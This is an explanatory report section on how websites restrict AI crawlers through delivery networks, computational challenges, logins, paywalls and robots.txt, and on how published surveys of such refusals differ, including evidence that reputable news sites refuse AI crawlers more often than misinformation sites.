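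### Detection by a delivery network

A content delivery network is a company's network of servers that sits between a site and its visitors, stores copies of pages and can block requests. Cloudflare's handles more than 20% of web domains. Because such a network handles requests from the same visitor to many sites, it can assess a request by the visitor's address and behaviour as well as the name the visitor gives. It may also check small technical features of the browser, a method called fingerprinting, and may deliver fake pages instead of an error or a CAPTCHA.

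Site owners need little skill to use this kind of detection, and Cloudflare offers its AI controls on its free plan. But owners don't know which crawlers are being refused. Cloudflare did not publish the list of AI crawlers that its "Block AI bots" button stopped in 2024, so Liu and colleagues sent requests to their own site under more than 600 names, with the button off and then on. They found that it stopped 17 AI crawlers.

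Many sites seem to have blocked the researchers' own software, although it was harmless. It controlled a real Chrome browser, sent an ordinary Chrome user agent and opened each site only to check whether it would respond. Of the 10,000 most popular sites, 1,487 returned an error, which the researchers interpreted as a block on automated browsers in general. A web archive or fact-checking program that works the same way would presumably have received the same errors. Fake pages are worse for such a program than errors, because it may store or cite the text without detecting that it is fake.

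Cloudflare blocks bots by default unless it has verified them. To be verified, an operator must show that it represents itself honestly and doesn't abuse its access. In July 2026, Lee and Becker announced a more open verification procedure in *Your site, your rules*, but they admit that Cloudflare's wider system of trust may not reach beyond "users who can afford to be identifiable". It would probably miss a graduate student running a script, for example.

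### Computational challenges

A computational challenge makes the visitor's computer do a small calculation before the page opens. Anubis, a free program that many open-source projects adopted in 2025, works this way. The server sends random text and a short script. The browser tries one number after another, combines each with the text and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable string of digits. It stops when the string begins with enough zeros, and the server can check the answer by running the hash function once.

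Each digit has 16 possible values, so finding a string with *d* leading zeros takes 16^*d* attempts on average. For four zeros that is 65,536. A machine that makes a million attempts a second needs about 0.07 seconds, which a reader won't notice. A crawler that had to solve a new challenge for each of a million pages would need about 18 hours of processor time, which would be a nuisance for a hobbyist but cost a large company very little. Adding a fifth zero multiplies the work by 16 for crawlers and readers alike. An old phone that manages 100,000 attempts a second would then take about ten seconds to open a page.

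The challenge is a calculation that runs as a script, so it blocks any visitor that doesn't run scripts, including many archiving tools and feed readers. It probably blocks AI assistants too, since Chen and colleagues found that no service they tested could read text that appears only when a page's JavaScript runs. A site that uses a challenge to block bulk scrapers may therefore also disappear from AI assistants' answers to users' questions, unless the software lets the assistants' fetchers through.

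### Allowlists, logins and paywalls

A site with an allowlist refuses all crawlers except those it has approved. Southern (2026), in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*, reported in June 2026 that the news agency Reuters and the magazine *Time* now treat AI bots this way. A blocklist goes out of date whenever somebody launches a new crawler, while an allowlist refuses new crawlers until staff approve them. That suits a publisher who wants to negotiate with each AI company. But reviewing requests takes staff time, and the approach works against small or new operators, who may not know whom to ask. A fact-checking group that runs its own fetcher needs access to Reuters more than to most sites, and it could have to wait for approval just as a commercial scraper would.

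Requiring a login lets a site see who is reading, hold each account to its terms of use and close any account that copies too much. But the site loses casual readers who arrive from a search and won't register, and its pages drop out of search results unless it exempts search engine crawlers. Archives generally can't copy pages behind the login, and the terms may forbid automated reading even by outside researchers who sign in.

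These losses matter less to a large discussion platform, whose regular users already have accounts. In mid-2023 Twitter, now X, began requiring a login to read posts, and its owner Elon Musk blamed scraping by AI companies. It soon let people without accounts open links to single posts again. Reddit has kept most discussions open to people without accounts, but in 2024 it changed its robots.txt to disallow crawlers in general while selling access to selected companies. Google still uses Reddit heavily. In November 2026, in one of Meng Liu's samples, its AI Overviews cited Reddit on about half of the searches where Reddit ranked in the top ten.

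Paywalls usually predate the dispute over AI, and they are the only barrier here that earns money from readers. They are also the most severe, because they block everyone who can't or won't pay. A volunteer who wants to check one sentence in a local newspaper may have to buy a month's subscription.

### Blocking by default

Few site owners study these choices closely, so the default setting matters. In Meng Liu's sample, 14,638 sites blocked Google-Extended, nearly two thirds of them through a robots.txt file that Cloudflare manages for its customers. A researcher who treats each of those files as a publisher's considered decision will overestimate how many publishers deliberately chose to block Google-Extended.

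Cloudflare first let customers block AI crawlers with one click in July 2024, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*. A year later, the company made blocking the default for new domains and asked their owners whether to admit AI crawlers. By September 2025, 3.8 million domains used Cloudflare's managed robots.txt to refuse AI training on their content (Cloudflare, 2025).

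On 1 July 2026, Lee and Becker announced a stricter Cloudflare policy for 15 September. They divided AI traffic into search, training and "agent", which includes user-triggered fetchers. On new domains, Cloudflare would block training and agent traffic on every page that carried advertising. It would also apply the strictest relevant rule to any crawler with several purposes. Googlebot, Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot collect pages for both search and training, so a site that blocked training would have shut them out and disappeared from those search engines.

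Cloudflare withdrew most of this before it took effect. Lee, in *Say it once*, announced on 21 August that new customers would start with no blocks at all unless they said that they earned money from advertising. For those who did, the default would be a new setting that disallows training. A search company whose crawler also collects training data could avoid a block under this setting if it met four conditions:

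- It respects a site's refusal of training in robots.txt.
- It lets sites opt out of AI summaries.
- It shows owners which of their pages it made available for training, and how the pages performed in search.
- It can show publicly that refusing training does not harm a site's ordinary search results.

Cloudflare announced the final version on 15 September in *Have it both ways* (2026), which presents it as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Rijo (2026) explains the settings in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*. If a site owner chooses "Disallow AI Training", Cloudflare's servers block crawlers that only collect training data, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. Apple's, Google's and Microsoft's crawlers still get every page, with a request in robots.txt not to train on it. The stricter "Block" setting now shuts those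 three companies' crawlers out completely, even for search. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, notes that Google and Apple already honour the request but Bing does not yet support it in robots.txt. Rijo gives early 2027 as the target for Bing's support.

The result favours companies that own a search engine. Publishers block OpenAI's training crawler from fetching their pages, but they let Google's crawler in and rely on what Google says about how the content will be used.

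The change between July and August matters more for fact-checking. The July default would have stopped user-triggered fetchers on the advertising-funded pages of every new domain, and many free news sites depend on advertising. The August default refuses only training. Some accounts, including Chowdhury's, still describe the July plan, and anyone who relies on them will think Cloudflare closed far more of the web to live checks than it did.

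### What blocking does to a publisher's own traffic

In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2026) tested whether newspapers that block AI crawlers lose any visits besides those from bots. These newspapers had added rules against the crawlers to robots.txt, mostly in 2023. Zhao and Berman used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in visits at newspapers that blocked with the change over the same weeks at newspapers that had not, or not yet.

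Suppose a newspaper blocks AI crawlers and its weekly visits fall from 1,000,000 to 900,000, while visits to the others fall by 3%. The study works in logarithms, so the estimated effect is

ln(0.90) − ln(0.97) = −0.105 − (−0.030) = −0.075

or a loss of about 7%. This is valid only if the newspaper would have followed the others had it not blocked. Zhao and Berman found no sign of a different trend in the 24 weeks before blocking, and recent falls in traffic did not predict who would block.

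Their actual estimate is close to the example. Within six weeks of blocking, total visits were about 7% lower than they would otherwise have been, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 13%. These figures come from SimilarWeb, a company that estimates websites' traffic, and might include visits from some of the bots that the newspapers had just blocked. Zhao and Berman therefore repeated the calculation with a panel of US households whose desktop browsing the research firm Comscore records. The estimated loss was similar, at about 6%, but the interval ran from a loss of 14% to a gain of 2%, so the panel gives no firm evidence that human readers left.

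There are other reasons not to rely on the 7% figure. The main sample has only 30 newspaper sites, of which 24 blocked at some point. The effect is no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and in a larger sample it is absent among publishers ranked below the top 100. It is also unclear what would cause such a fast loss. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked newspapers less often, so fewer people thought to visit them. But a new rule against GPTBot can't remove anything from a model that OpenAI has already trained, and chatbots sent few readers to news sites before May 2024, when the study's main period ends. Some newspapers may have changed something else in the same weeks. Zhao and Berman checked for this in robots.txt, where 19 of the 24 had made no other change, but a new paywall or a redesigned home page might not show up there.

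The study's first version, from December 2025, reported a 23% loss. The April 2026 revision lowered this to 7%, but the 23% figure, which PPC Land put in the headline of *Blocking AI crawlers backfired*, still circulates.

Zhao and Berman count a rule against any AI crawler as blocking, so their study can't show which kind of crawler it hurts a site to block. Lin (2026) separates the kinds. According to Meng Liu's summary, news sites lose traffic rank when they block OpenAI's search crawler but not when they block its training crawler, GPTBot. This makes sense, since only the search crawler can lead to a link that somebody clicks. Rank is relative to other sites, so the finding doesn't show how many readers a site loses. Lin's study is still the more useful of the two for a publisher who wants to refuse training with little loss of traffic, and it supports blocking only GPTBot.

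Publishers' behaviour suggests that they see the same difference. On 31 August 2026, Google began letting every website opt out of AI Overviews and its other generative search features, and promised that opting out would not affect a site's place in ordinary search. Meng Liu studied 14,871 sites that already blocked at least one AI crawler and found that Google was still citing more than 99.5% of them in AI Overviews a week after the change. A separate sample showed no sign of later departures by mid-November. Sites that had refused to supply training data, when refusing had no downside, almost all stayed in a product that still sends them some visitors.

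Publishers may be waiting for evidence. Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use* reported in June that publishers who depend on advertising were least able to risk trying the opt-out. Reuters, which had just put AI crawlers on an allowlist, could not decide whether to opt out of Google's AI features because it did not know how many readers they sent. "There's not enough data," said Phil Andraos, the general manager of Reuters Digital.

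## Counting how much of the web is closed to AI

Published estimates of how many websites refuse AI crawlers run from under 1% to about 80%. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) found that 0.70% of German sites had opted out of AI training by October 2026. BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* reports that 79% of leading British and American news sites refuse at least one training crawler. Both figures can be right, because the two surveys counted different things. Anyone who runs such a survey has to choose which sites to include, how to weight them, which crawlers to look for and what to count as closed.

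Nearly all the surveys rely on robots.txt files, which are public, quick to fetch and often preserved in web archives. The surveys therefore count the restrictions that sites declare and provide little information about firewalls or paywalls.

### The 2024 starting point

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined about 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three public collections of training data, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Their "head" sample combined the 2,000 domains with the most text in each collection, about 3,950 without duplicates. Their second sample was 10,000 domains chosen at random from the 10.1 million that appear in all three collections. For each domain, they used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to recover monthly copies of robots.txt and the terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

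A domain counted as restricted only if its robots.txt closed the whole site to at least one crawler on a set list. The list covered five AI companies, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. Most results are given in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three collections came from restricted domains. By April 2024 the share was 5% to 7%, depending on the collection. In the head sample, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Nearly 45% of the tokens from news sites in that sample came from restricted domains.

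Longpre and colleagues also counted domains without weighting them by text, and found that 26.5% of the 2,000 largest domains were restricted, compared with 3.4% of the random sample. A single study using one definition of "restricted" produced figures from 3.4% to 45% for the same month.

Most of the change came after August 2023, when OpenAI announced GPTBot and explained how sites could refuse it. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, counted the sites that named GPTBot, using monthly crawls by HTTP Archive, a project that records how millions of websites are built. The number rose from zero to almost 125,000 that month and reached 578,000 by November.

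Accounts of the next two years differ. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* followed 51,605 sites that stayed among the 100,000 most popular from October 2022 to October 2024, and found that restrictions grew slowly after an early surge. A few sites removed theirs, probably after signing licences. But according to HTTP Archive's *SEO* (2025), the share of all desktop sites that name GPTBot rose from 2.9% in 2024 to 4.5% in 2025. Perhaps most owners of popular sites decided early whether to restrict AI crawlers, and smaller sites followed, many of them through settings that their platforms chose.

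### Which sites

Popular sites disallow AI crawlers more often than less popular ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined the robots.txt files of the million sites that Chrome users visit most. They found that 10.6% of these sites disallowed GPTBot from the whole site, compared with 13.4% of the top 100,000 and 25.2% of the top thousand.

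Refusal rates also vary by type of site. GPTBot was refused by 4.0% of shopping sites, 9.0% of education sites and more than 14% of sites that Cloudflare's web filter classes as news and politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also checked 3,668 news outlets that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check has assessed, and 34.2% of them refused it. The rate for "news sites" can therefore differ greatly depending on which sites are counted, even within one paper. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that reputable outlets refuse far more often than misinformation sites, so the quality of the outlets in a sample also affects its result.

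Surveys of hand-picked publishers give even higher figures. BuzzStream, which sells public relations software, surveyed the 50 most visited news sites in Britain and the 50 most visited in the United States, almost 100 sites after removing duplicates. FT Strategies, a consultancy that sells publishers advice about AI, read the files of 70 publishers on 14 July 2026. It chose them to show a range of practices and warns that they do not represent the world's news industry. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* tracks about 500 publishers. IPTC is a technical standards body for the news industry, and one of the opt-out signals it tracks is its own.

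The table keeps to a single crawler, GPTBot, so that most of the variation comes from the choice of sites. Its lowest figure comes from the startup websites that Mehri and colleagues sampled, whose owners mostly want AI systems to find them. (Mehri and colleagues sell a service that measures how visible companies are in AI answers.)

| Sites | Date | Share that disallow GPTBot |
|---|---|---|
| 569 startup websites (Mehri and colleagues) | October 2026 | 1.9% |
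| Top million sites (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | September 2025 | 10.6% |
| Top thousand sites (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | September 2025 | 25.2% |
| 3,668 rated news outlets (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | September 2025 | 34.2% |
| About 500 publishers (IPTC) | November 2026 | 38.1% |
| 70 large publishers (FT Strategies) | July 2026 | 56% |
| Almost 100 leading UK and US news sites (BuzzStream) | 2025 | 62% |

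The share of news sites that refuse AI crawlers also varies by country. Richard Fletcher's factsheet for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, covered the 15 most used online news sources in each of ten countries. At the end of 2023, 48% of them refused OpenAI's crawlers, but the rate was 79% in the United States and 20% in both Mexico and Poland. A sample of British and American sites therefore probably overstates closure elsewhere. The national figures are also fragile because, with 15 sites per country, 20% is only three sites, and one more refusal would raise it to 27%.

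Errors in a small survey can matter as much. BuzzStream reports that 14% of its sample, or about 14 sites, refused all eleven crawler names it checked. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) uses BuzzStream's data but lists 17 such sites among the 50 biggest alone. One of the 17 is the *Wall Street Journal*. Yet Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that it allowed OpenAI's crawlers while refusing others in September 2025, and FT Strategies also found that it allowed OpenAI's crawlers in July 2026. The newspaper may have changed its file twice, or BuzzStream may have misread it.

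### How much each site counts

A percentage of sites counts a village choir's website the same as the *New York Times*. Longpre and colleagues weighted sites by tokens to measure how much training text was closing. For fact-checking, each site should be weighted by how often it is needed to check claims, but none of these surveys does this.

If *w* is the weight of a group of sites and *r* is the share of that group that is closed, the overall rate is the sum of *w* × *r* over all groups. Different weights alone can explain why the rate is below 4% for all sites but above half for leading news sites.

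Imagine a country with 100,000 websites. A hundred are leading news sites, and 56% of them disallow GPTBot, as in FT Strategies' sample. Another 1,000 are popular sites of other kinds, and 25% of those disallow it, as in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's top thousand. The other 98,900 are small sites, of which 2% disallow it. That rate is invented, like the sizes of the groups, but it is in line with what Lawenda found. The number of closed sites is

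56 + 250 + 1,978 = 2,284

or 2.3% of the total. The leading news sites make up one site in a thousand, so they barely affect the national rate. If all hundred of them refused GPTBot, it would rise by only 0.04 percentage points.

Now suppose a fact-checking system takes half its evidence from the leading news sites, 30% from the other popular sites and 20% from the small ones. Weighted by use, the rate is

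(0.5 × 0.56) + (0.3 × 0.25) + (0.2 × 0.02) = 0.359

2.3% of the country's sites disallow GPTBot, but those sites supply about 36% of the system's evidence. GPTBot collects training data, so neither figure measures the share of checks that would fail.

### Which crawlers

IPTC's tracker is more useful than most surveys because it reports separately the share of publishers that disallow each of 63 user agents. In late November 2026, 41.3% of the publishers it tracks disallowed CCBot and 38.1% disallowed GPTBot. The rates were 20.0% for OAI-SearchBot, 18.3% for Claude-User and 1.2% for Microsoft's Bingbot. About 11% disallowed the Internet Archive's crawler under at least one of its names, and 50.9% disallowed none of the 63 agents.

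Many headlines instead give the share of sites that refuse at least one crawler on a list. That share can't be lower than the rate for any single crawler on the list, and adding names can only raise it or leave it unchanged. BuzzStream's 79% is the share of news sites that refuse at least one of six training crawlers. Sites refused CCBot most often, at 75%, and Google-Extended least often, at 46%, so the 79% figure greatly overstates how many refuse Google's AI training. Tobitt compares the 79% with an earlier count by *Press Gazette*, in which 61 of 106 big news sites, or 58%, refused at least one AI crawler in February 2024. Refusals have probably become more common, but the two counts used different lists of sites, so the 21-point difference is a rough guide at best.

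BuzzStream also found that 71% of the sites refuse at least one of four search crawlers and user-triggered fetchers. This figure should be read with care because the name refused most often, at 66%, is Claude-Web, which Longpre and colleagues report that Anthropic does not recognise as its own. A rule against Claude-Web suggests that a publisher wanted to keep Anthropic out, but it probably blocks nothing. BuzzStream did not check Claude-SearchBot or Claude-User, which Anthropic does document. Of the other three names, 49% of the sites refused OAI-SearchBot, 40% refused ChatGPT-User and 17% refused Perplexity-User. BuzzStream separately counted PerplexityBot, which builds Perplexity's search index, and found that 67% of the sites refused it.

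FT Strategies found a much wider gap between the blocking of training and search crawlers. Of its 70 publishers, 39 blocked GPTBot from their whole site, but only 16 did the same to OAI-SearchBot. Twenty-three blocked GPTBot but gave OAI-SearchBot at least some access, and all 70 gave Googlebot some access. IPTC found a similar gap, with 38.1% for GPTBot and 20.0% for OAI-SearchBot. BuzzStream's gap was narrower, at 62% for training and 49% for search. This might mean that publishers have since reopened their sites to search crawlers, or that the biggest British and American sites are stricter than the rest.

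The lower rates apply to a fact-checker that relies on OpenAI's search index. Among FT Strategies' publishers, 23% shut out OAI-SearchBot. Using that figure instead of 56% for the imaginary country's news sites would cut their contribution to the weighted rate from 28 points to about 11.

### What counts as closed

Some surveys count sites that merely name a crawler, which a site may do to allow it or to keep it out of one folder. These include HTTP Archive's survey, which gives 4.5% for GPTBot, and Calvano's, which found that almost 21% of the top thousand sites have rules for it. Among the startups Mehri and colleagues studied, 17.9% named an AI crawler, but only 3.2% blocked a training crawler and 0.5% a search crawler. Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, reports in *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) that 64% of newspaper sites name an AI crawler in a Disallow rule. That is closer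 to a count of refusals, though such a rule may cover only part of a site.

Partial restrictions are common on large sites. Calvano gives the example of Vimeo, a video platform whose robots.txt file disallows GPTBot everywhere except the blog and several marketing sections. Longpre and colleagues would not have counted Vimeo as restricted, but a survey that tests only the home page's address would count it as closed.

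FT Strategies shows how much the definition matters by publishing three totals for the same 70 files. Sixty-six publishers (94%) restricted at least one AI crawler in some way, including through rules meant for every crawler. Sixty (86%) restricted an AI crawler by name, and 57 (81%) blocked at least one AI crawler completely.

A site can also refuse AI crawlers without naming them, by using a wildcard rule that disallows all crawlers. Fletcher counted these sites as refusing OpenAI, but Lawenda did not count them as opting out. Including them would have raised Lawenda's range from 0.70–3.82% to 1.19–4.03%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's 10.6% must include them, because only about 7% of the robots.txt files they counted named GPTBot (35.9% had rules for named crawlers, and 19.9% of those named GPTBot). At least about a third of the refusals behind the 10.6% must therefore come from rules that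 don't name GPTBot. Many of those sites may have closed to all crawlers long before AI companies had any.

The choice of denominator can change a result almost as much. Only 55.6% of the million sites in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample had a robots.txt file, so dividing by only those sites gives a rate about 1.8 times as high as dividing by all of them.

Terms of service produce the largest figures, though most crawlers don't read them. Longpre and colleagues found that 45% of the tokens in C4 came from sites whose terms restricted crawling or AI use, about nine times the share closed by robots.txt. Lawenda also looked for terms that reserve a site's content from data mining or AI training, and found them on at most 0.092% of reachable sites in any of five countries. The two results are hard to compare because Longpre and colleagues included general bans on crawling, which many large sites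 have had for years, and weighted sites by how much text they contained.

### Platforms that opt out for their customers

The surveys above treat a rule in robots.txt as the site's own position. Lawenda tried to find out who had written the rule. The survey started with every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that Common Crawl had recorded between July and September 2026, plus some Polish domains from older crawls and links. A crawler visited them in October, and 3,445,751 sites responded.

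Lawenda counted a site as opting out if its robots.txt barred a named AI crawler from the whole site, or if the site carried one of several other signals against AI training. The most common other signal was a line in the Content Signals format, which Cloudflare introduced in 2025 to let sites allow or refuse search, AI answers and training separately. By this count, 45,837 sites (1.3%) opted out. National rates ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

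Lawenda then compared the files with the templates that website platforms and hosting companies write for their customers. These companies' default settings produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs, 71% of the Slovak ones, and between 15% and 20% of those in the other three countries.

Most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs came from a single company, Shoptet, which runs online shops for other businesses. Its template adds a line that allows search but refuses AI training. Archived copies of 25 shops' files show that 23 gained the line between a capture in early to mid-August and one in the first half of September 2026. When Lawenda opened a trial shop in November, the setting was already selected. The higher Czech and Slovak rates mostly reflect who hosts the shops rather than national attitudes. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from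 2.94% to 0.88%, not far from Germany's.

Few owners change such settings, whatever the default. Shoptet and IdoSell both refuse AI crawlers by default, and the opt-out was in place on 60% to 67% of Shoptet's Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops and 95% of IdoSell's Polish shops. Where owners had to turn on an opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% did. On Squarespace, 0.19% did, far below the 17% that *Somesite I Used To Crawl* found among professional artists, who have more reason than most to care.

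Lawenda calls this "delegated consent". The shop owners don't necessarily object to the setting, since some may have seen it and agreed. It is unsettled whether a platform's default legally counts as the owner's decision. Even among the files that matched no template and no other site's file, 43% appeared to come from software rather than the owners.

A platform's default setting can also change the national rate without affecting fact-checking much. Suppose 5,000 of the small sites in the imaginary country are shops on one platform, which switches on an opt-out that 60% of them keep. The number of closed sites rises from 2,284 to about 5,200, and the national rate more than doubles. Few fact-checks need an online shop, and a line like Shoptet's doesn't block search. In Lawenda's data, 93% of Czech opt-outs covered training only. The share was between 45% and 75% in Poland, Hungary and Germany,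 because more files there also blocked AI search crawlers and assistants.

### What lists from Common Crawl leave out

Sites that refuse CCBot rarely enter Common Crawl's index, so a list of domains taken from the index will miss many of the sites that a survey of refusals is meant to count. Researchers use such lists because they are free and most national registries don't publish lists of their own.

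Slovakia's registry does, which let Lawenda measure the error. From all 493,505 registered Slovak domains, Lawenda drew 10,000 at random and reached 7,787. Of these, 2,010 were on the Common Crawl list, and 2.94% of them opted out. The other 5,777 were missing from the list, and their rate was 4.78%. Together they give

(2,010 × 2.94% + 5,777 × 4.78%) ÷ 7,787 = 4.30%

with a 95% interval from 3.87% to 4.78%. A survey that used only the list would report 2.94% and miss 1.36 of the 4.30 points, or about a third of the opt-outs. Sites that refuse CCBot account for the gap. They made up 2.75% of the unlisted sites but only 0.35% of the listed ones. Opt-outs that did not name CCBot were about as common in both groups.

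The missing sites also inflate the share of opt-outs produced by platform defaults, which was 71% on the Slovak list but only 30% in the random sample. Cloudflare's managed robots.txt, which customers choose to switch on, disallows CCBot, and 46 of the 47 sampled sites that used it were missing from the list. The 78% for the Czech Republic is probably too high for the same reason, but measuring the error would require a random sample of Czech domains.

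Longpre and colleagues also drew their domains from Common Crawl data, but the crawls behind their three collections ended by June 2023, before most sites had begun to refuse AI crawlers. The error in their random sample is therefore likely to be small, but it would be larger if the study were repeated with a collection built today.

IPTC avoids a similar mistake by keeping publishers that refuse its own crawler in the total, since it can still read their robots.txt files. (Its page says that dropping them would bias the percentages upward. Dropping the publishers most likely to refuse would push them down.)

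### Closures that robots.txt does not record

Few studies have measured both active blocking and robots.txt rules on the same sites. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) did so for 4,705 popular sites in October 2026. The researchers requested each page several times within a minute or two and changed only the user agent, the name a crawler sends with its request, so any consistent difference in the responses had to come from that name.

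Robots.txt disallowed user-triggered fetchers on 7% of the sites and training crawlers on 13%. Between 18% and 28% of sites refused requests that identified themselves as an AI crawler or fetcher, depending on the name used, but only 0.5% refused a request that identified itself as the Firefox browser. About 88% of the refusals to fetchers came from sites whose robots.txt did not disallow the fetcher, so a survey of robots.txt files would have missed them. Of the sites that did disallow a fetcher, 62% served it the page anyway.

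The refusal rates overstate how often sites refuse the companies' own programs. Chen and colleagues sent requests under those programs' names from their own network, and a server that checks addresses would have treated them as impostors. So they had Anthropic's real fetcher try 180 pages that had been denied to their imitation of it, and it retrieved 77%. The fetcher skipped another 14% because of robots.txt or another opt-out, and the sites blocked only 2%.

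A small fact-checking group that runs its own software has no published addresses that sites can use to verify it. The best indication of how often sites would refuse it may come from an invented research bot that Chen and colleagues included, whose name no server could have recognised. Sites refused that bot 5.7% of the time. They refused the default name of a common Python library for downloading pages 23.1% of the time, so the group would probably be refused less often if it gave its program an honest name of its own.

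Paywalls don't show up in robots.txt. Longpre and colleagues' annotators found paywalls on 24.6% of the 2,000 largest domains and 1.6% of a random sample of domains. A newspaper that shows its articles only to subscribers but has no rule about AI crawlers would count as open in every robots.txt survey described here.

Licences can cause the opposite error. A publisher may disallow a company's crawler but send that company articles through a private feed. FT Strategies found that the Spanish newspaper *El País* disallows PerplexityBot, although its owner, PRISA Media, has a partnership with Perplexity. A robots.txt survey would record the newspaper as closed to Perplexity even if Perplexity receives its articles another way.

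## Testing whether reliable sources close first

An average refusal rate does not show which sites refuse AI crawlers. If accurate news sites refuse them and inaccurate ones do not, the pages that stay open will be less reliable than the web as a whole, even if few sites close.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested this using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, whose reviewers grade news outlets on political bias and factual accuracy. The reputable group has 3,369 sites with high or very high grades for factual reporting, high overall credibility and at most a mild political leaning. The misinformation group has 710 sites classed as questionable or as promoting conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, all with low or very low grades. Outlets with a mixed record are in neither group.

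The researchers compiled 63 names of AI crawlers and fetchers and looked for them in each site's robots.txt file. They requested the files three times, from servers in seven places around the world, and kept the most permissive valid response. This reduced the risk of mistaking a temporary fault or a regional block for a site's policy. A site counted as restrictive if its file barred at least one of the 63 names from the whole site.

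Among the sites that still worked, 3,179 reputable and 493 misinformation sites had a valid file. Of these, 60.0% of reputable sites and 9.1% of misinformation sites barred at least one AI crawler. Reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers in their files, compared with 0.77 for misinformation sites.

Six sets of archived files, taken four months apart, show when the gap opened. The share of reputable sites barring AI crawlers was 23% in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot. It reached 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. The share of misinformation sites doing so rose from 4.6% to 9.2% over the whole period. In four of the six sets, misinformation sites barred PetalBot more often than any other crawler. The Chinese company Huawei runs PetalBot mainly for its search engine, so some of these sites' few refusals may have had little to do with AI.

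After May 2024, reputable sites mostly added more AI crawlers to block lists they already had. The share that barred GPTBot was 52.7% that month and 52.5% a year later, while the share that barred ClaudeBot rose from 6.5% to 42.0%. By May 2025, 45.1% also barred ChatGPT-User, which matters more to a live fact-check than any training crawler.

### Active blocks of ClaudeBot

The two groups differ much less in which crawlers their servers refuse. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each home page under a name of their own, then again as ClaudeBot and as Anthropic-AI, another name that sites associate with Anthropic. They counted a site as blocking a name if it answered the first request but refused the one under that name. By this measure, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked ClaudeBot, and 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation sites blocked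 Anthropic-AI.

Of the 486 reputable sites that blocked both names, 230 also barred both in robots.txt, compared with only one of the 56 misinformation sites that blocked both. The reputable sites' blocks look more like part of a policy. Many of the misinformation sites' blocks may come from a hosting company's or firewall's default settings, which the owner may never have looked at, but the study did not investigate who had set them. Some of the sites that refused might still let the real ClaudeBot in, as in other tests that imitate a crawler.

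A crawler that obeys robots.txt can be shut out by either that file or an active block. If every reputable site with an active block also barred ClaudeBot in robots.txt, about 40% of reputable sites would be closed to a compliant ClaudeBot. If no misinformation site used both barriers, about 28% of that group would be closed, the highest possible total. These assumptions minimize the gap, but reputable sites would still be closed more often, by about 12 percentage points. This figure is approximate because the two measurements cover slightly different sets of sites. A crawler that identified itself but ignored robots.txt would be refused about equally often in both groups.

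### Ratings, language and popularity

Media Bias/Fact Check's grades are human judgements of whole outlets, not individual articles, and they cover mainly English-language sources. There is less room for a gap in refusal rates between reliable and unreliable sites in countries where few leading news sites refuse AI crawlers, such as Mexico and Poland at the end of 2023.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did a separate count using the same ratings, but included the outlets with mixed factual grades that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues left out. They found that 55.4% of outlets with high grades barred GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those with mixed grades and 3.7% of those with low grades. Mixed-grade outlets were therefore much closer to low-grade outlets than to high-grade ones in how often they barred it.

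They also used a measure that doesn't depend on the ratings. An earlier study had scored websites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared them on Twitter. Among about 15,200 scored sites, 18.5% of those with a balanced audience blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7% of those with a strongly partisan audience on either side. In September 2022, before many sites began blocking AI crawlers, the two groups had blocked Common Crawl's crawler at similar rates, 2.6% and 3.0%. Partisan sites aren't necessarily inaccurate, but this result makes it less likely that the gap comes from one organisation's grading.

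The largest count, *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons* (Zhu, 2026), is a set of conference slides on 9,611 news and media publishers. Among outlets with high factual grades, 47% barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 8% of those with low grades. Zhu also compared how the same publisher treats the same company's training and search crawlers. High-grade outlets restricted training crawlers more often than search crawlers by 18 percentage points, and low-grade outlets by 4, so the gap between reliable and unreliable outlets is 14 points narrower for search. But Zhu finds that restrictions on search began to catch up after July 2024, when Cloudflare's one-click tool made it easy to block both kinds of crawler at once.

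Popularity could explain part of the gap, since popular sites refuse AI crawlers more often and reputable news sites tend to be more popular. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared the popularity ranks of reputable and misinformation sites that barred a crawler. The two groups had a similar pattern down to about rank 10,000 and then diverged, so they concluded that popularity alone doesn't explain the difference. This check is weak because it leaves out the sites that barred no crawlers. A stronger one would compare refusal rates between reputable and misinformation sites of similar rank. Of the 14 working misinformation sites in the top 10,000, four (29%) barred an AI crawler. That is about three times the rate for misinformation sites as a whole, though 14 sites is a very small sample.

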